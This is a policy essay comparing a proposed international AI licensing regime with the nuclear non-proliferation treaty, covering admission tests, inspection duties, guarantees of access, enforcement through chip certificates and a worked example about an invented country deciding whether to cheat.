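The test for admission would have to measure safety, because a test of capability would encourage states to build first and apply afterwards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology. Rewarding capability in this way is tolerable for nuclear energy, since a state can run excellent power stations without having a bomb. It would be riskier for AI, because the same model may be both useful and dangerous.

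Letting excluded states qualify for a licence by passing a test would offer them little if only two countries could afford to take it. Belfield expected a frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade if trends continued, with the computers costing roughly ten times as much. Excluded states might therefore need a way to buy into a shared project, with votes as well as access. We can't use nuclear history to estimate how many would apply for a licence, because the NPT gave states no way to apply for nuclear-weapon status.

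### What the licensed would owe

When non-nuclear states refused stronger inspections, they cited the slow disarmament of the five recognised nuclear powers. Nobody verified that disarmament. An AI regime could avoid this problem by giving licence holders duties that outsiders can check, such as letting evaluators test a model before release, reporting serious accidents and declaring large training runs.

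Wasil and colleagues cite the 1972 convention banning biological weapons as a warning about treaties without inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the ban, and only defectors brought it to light. By contrast, the START nuclear arms treaties let the Americans and Soviets inspect each other.

AI companies already accept some scrutiny. In November 2026, ten of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a Paris declaration. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

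Evaluators from unlicensed states would make such duties more credible. Belfield goes further, describing chips that would start a frontier training run only after several parties approve it, which he likens to distributing a veto. Licence holders would probably resist giving outsiders that much power, or even much access. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The five nuclear-weapon states never let the others inspect their arsenals under the NPT, so there is no evidence of how much that would have increased cooperation.

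The regime would also have to protect unlicensed states from the licensed ones. The nuclear record shows most clearly that states built the bomb more because they felt threatened and had no protector they trusted than because the rules were unequal. A promise as vague as Security Council Resolution 255, which did not win India over in 1968, would not be enough.

For AI, a useful promise might include help defending hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, and a ban on using licensed systems to attack members. The September call contains neither. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that countries which mostly buy frontier models may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A guarantee may also work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a victim usually knows who fired a missile but may not know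 whose AI broke into its banks, and a protector can hardly punish an attacker it cannot identify.

### Access that one government cannot cut off

The NPT's main inducement was civilian technology, but the supply was often unreliable. The American order of June 2026 showed that access to AI can be unreliable too. According to War on the Rocks, the order followed a 24-hour scramble after Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and it is unclear whether any third party checked their claim.

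A useful guarantee of access would therefore need procedures as well as generous language. It could require the supplier's government to give notice and reasons before cutting off access, and to submit its evidence to reviewers from several countries. In an emergency the government could cut off access first, provided that the review followed within days and that hospitals and other essential users kept an older model. Access to more than one supplier would also help, especially if the suppliers answered to different governments.

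*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, advises India to join any open framework but to make oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. That resembles the bargain non-nuclear states struck in 1968.

Generous access could help excluded states build what the regime is meant to deny them. Civilian nuclear assistance may have helped some weapons programmes to start, and a country with unlimited use of a frontier model could train its own model to imitate it. Limits on bulk use would reduce this risk, but they would look like another unequal rule unless they also applied to customers in licensed states.

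### Leaving the regime and enforcing it

Members can leave the NPT easily, but evidently most have stayed. North Korea's withdrawal did harm because of what the country took with it, including plutonium, reactors and years of experience.

A state leaving an AI regime could keep its chips and copies of its models. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed electronic certificate. This would penalise leaving, but the issuer could also disable the data centres of a member that had done nothing wrong. Governments that remember June 2026 would be foolish to accept this unless several states shared control of the certificates. A simpler rule would end new chip deliveries to a departing state and require it to settle any accusation of cheating before its exit took effect.

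The regime could also expire unless members renewed it. Unlicensed states could then bargain at each renewal, but the Arab states' disappointment after 1995 suggests that they should vote for an extension only after earlier promises have been kept. If the term is short, though, states that expect the rules to lapse may start preparing for it.

Equal enforcement may matter more than equal rules, because Pakistan, Iran and North Korea resented favouritism at least as much as the NPT's two classes of states. If an AI agency could only refer breaches to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves or their friends.

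Automatic penalties would help. If a state failed an inspection, its certificate would lapse and exporters would have to stop selling it chips, without a Council vote. These penalties would be hard to impose on the United States, although the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips. Belfield thinks this gives allies some leverage over Washington, but he doubts that East Asian governments could hold out if Washington threatened to stop defending them. No nuclear regime has enforced its rules equally against strong and weak states, so nobody knows how much resentment equal enforcement would remove.

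### One country under two regimes

Suppose a regime starts in 2030. Calvera, an invented country with good engineers but no frontier developer, expects to be able to train a frontier model by 2035. Using foreign models is worth $8 billion a year to it. A licensed programme of its own would be worth 11 after the cost of inspections, and a secret one 12 if nobody found it. If inspectors did find it, Calvera would lose its chips and its foreign models and be 10 worse off than with no AI at all. With *p* as the chance of discovery in a year, the expected value of cheating is

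12(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 12 − 22*p*.

Under a *fixed list*, only states that had a frontier developer when the regime began may hold licences. Calvera can buy access, which is worth 8, or cheat, which is worth 12 − 22*p*, where *p* is the chance of discovery. It cheats if *p* is below about 18 percent. Under an *open standard*, it can also apply for a licence worth 11, so it cheats only if *p* is below about 4.5 percent.

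| Chance of discovery in a year | Fixed list | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5% | Secret programme | Secret programme |
| 4.5% to 18% | Secret programme | Licensed, inspected programme |
| Above 18% | Buys access | Licensed, inspected programme |

A fixed list of licensed developers leaves the world with one fewer frontier developer than an open standard would, but only if the inspectors are good. If they are mediocre, the excluded developer runs a secret programme instead of the inspected one it would have run under an open standard.

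These limits also depend on how reliable access is and whether a hostile neighbour holds a licence. If unreliable access cut the value of foreign models from 8 to 5, Calvera would cheat under the fixed list whenever the chance of discovery was below 32 percent. If a hostile neighbour held a licence, a working national model might be worth another 10 to Calvera, and the limit under the fixed list would rise to about 44 percent. Under the open standard it would fall to about 3 percent, because Calvera could get the same protection legally.

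The open standard works this well only if Calvera trusts the examiners. If Calvera expected them to reject half of all qualified applicants for political reasons, and a rejected applicant could still buy access, applying would be worth 9.5 on average. Calvera would then prefer to cheat whenever the chance of discovery was below about 11 percent.

If governments announced the cut-off for the fixed list in advance, states close to the frontier would rush to qualify before 2030. The NPT avoided this by using a date that had already passed.

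### Fewer developers or more consent

The case for keeping the list of licensees short is mostly practical. Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten very large companies, and thinks a chip registry could begin with reports from six. Each new licence adds a place where thieves could steal a model or a developer could lose control of one. Verification may also get harder over time because, as MIRI notes, better algorithms and hardware will let people train dangerous models with less computing power.

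That last point is also a reason not to rely on a short list, since a state that rejects the rules can evade them more easily as the necessary computing power shrinks. The Indian Express article warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and encourage a rival bloc. Rules that apply only to Western developers would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

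Belfield accepts that critics could call his agreement as unfair as the NPT, and that large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that American export controls already deny some countries advanced chips without offering them a way to qualify, which his agreement would do. This is a good answer to countries that the controls already shut out, but it will not persuade those that can buy chips freely today and would have to pass a test to keep buying them.

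Some critics reject the whole approach. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the NPT failed, since four more countries have acquired the bomb, and that American protection did more than the treaty to stop others. Protection did matter a great deal, but Israel probably had its first devices in 1967, before the treaty existed. That leaves three new nuclear states in more than half a century, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* objects from the opposite side, arguing that nobody should get a licence because no one knows how to control superintelligence.

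The United States is not offering to lead any licensing regime. The president's science adviser told the Security Council in September that the country rejects centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. Countries without frontier developers may therefore have to set some terms themselves. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that these countries open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits.

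Non-nuclear states had no such leverage in 1968, because the nuclear powers were not trying to sell them bombs. A small country that tried to use this leverage alone would probably just lose access to the best models, which is why LaForge and Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to act together.
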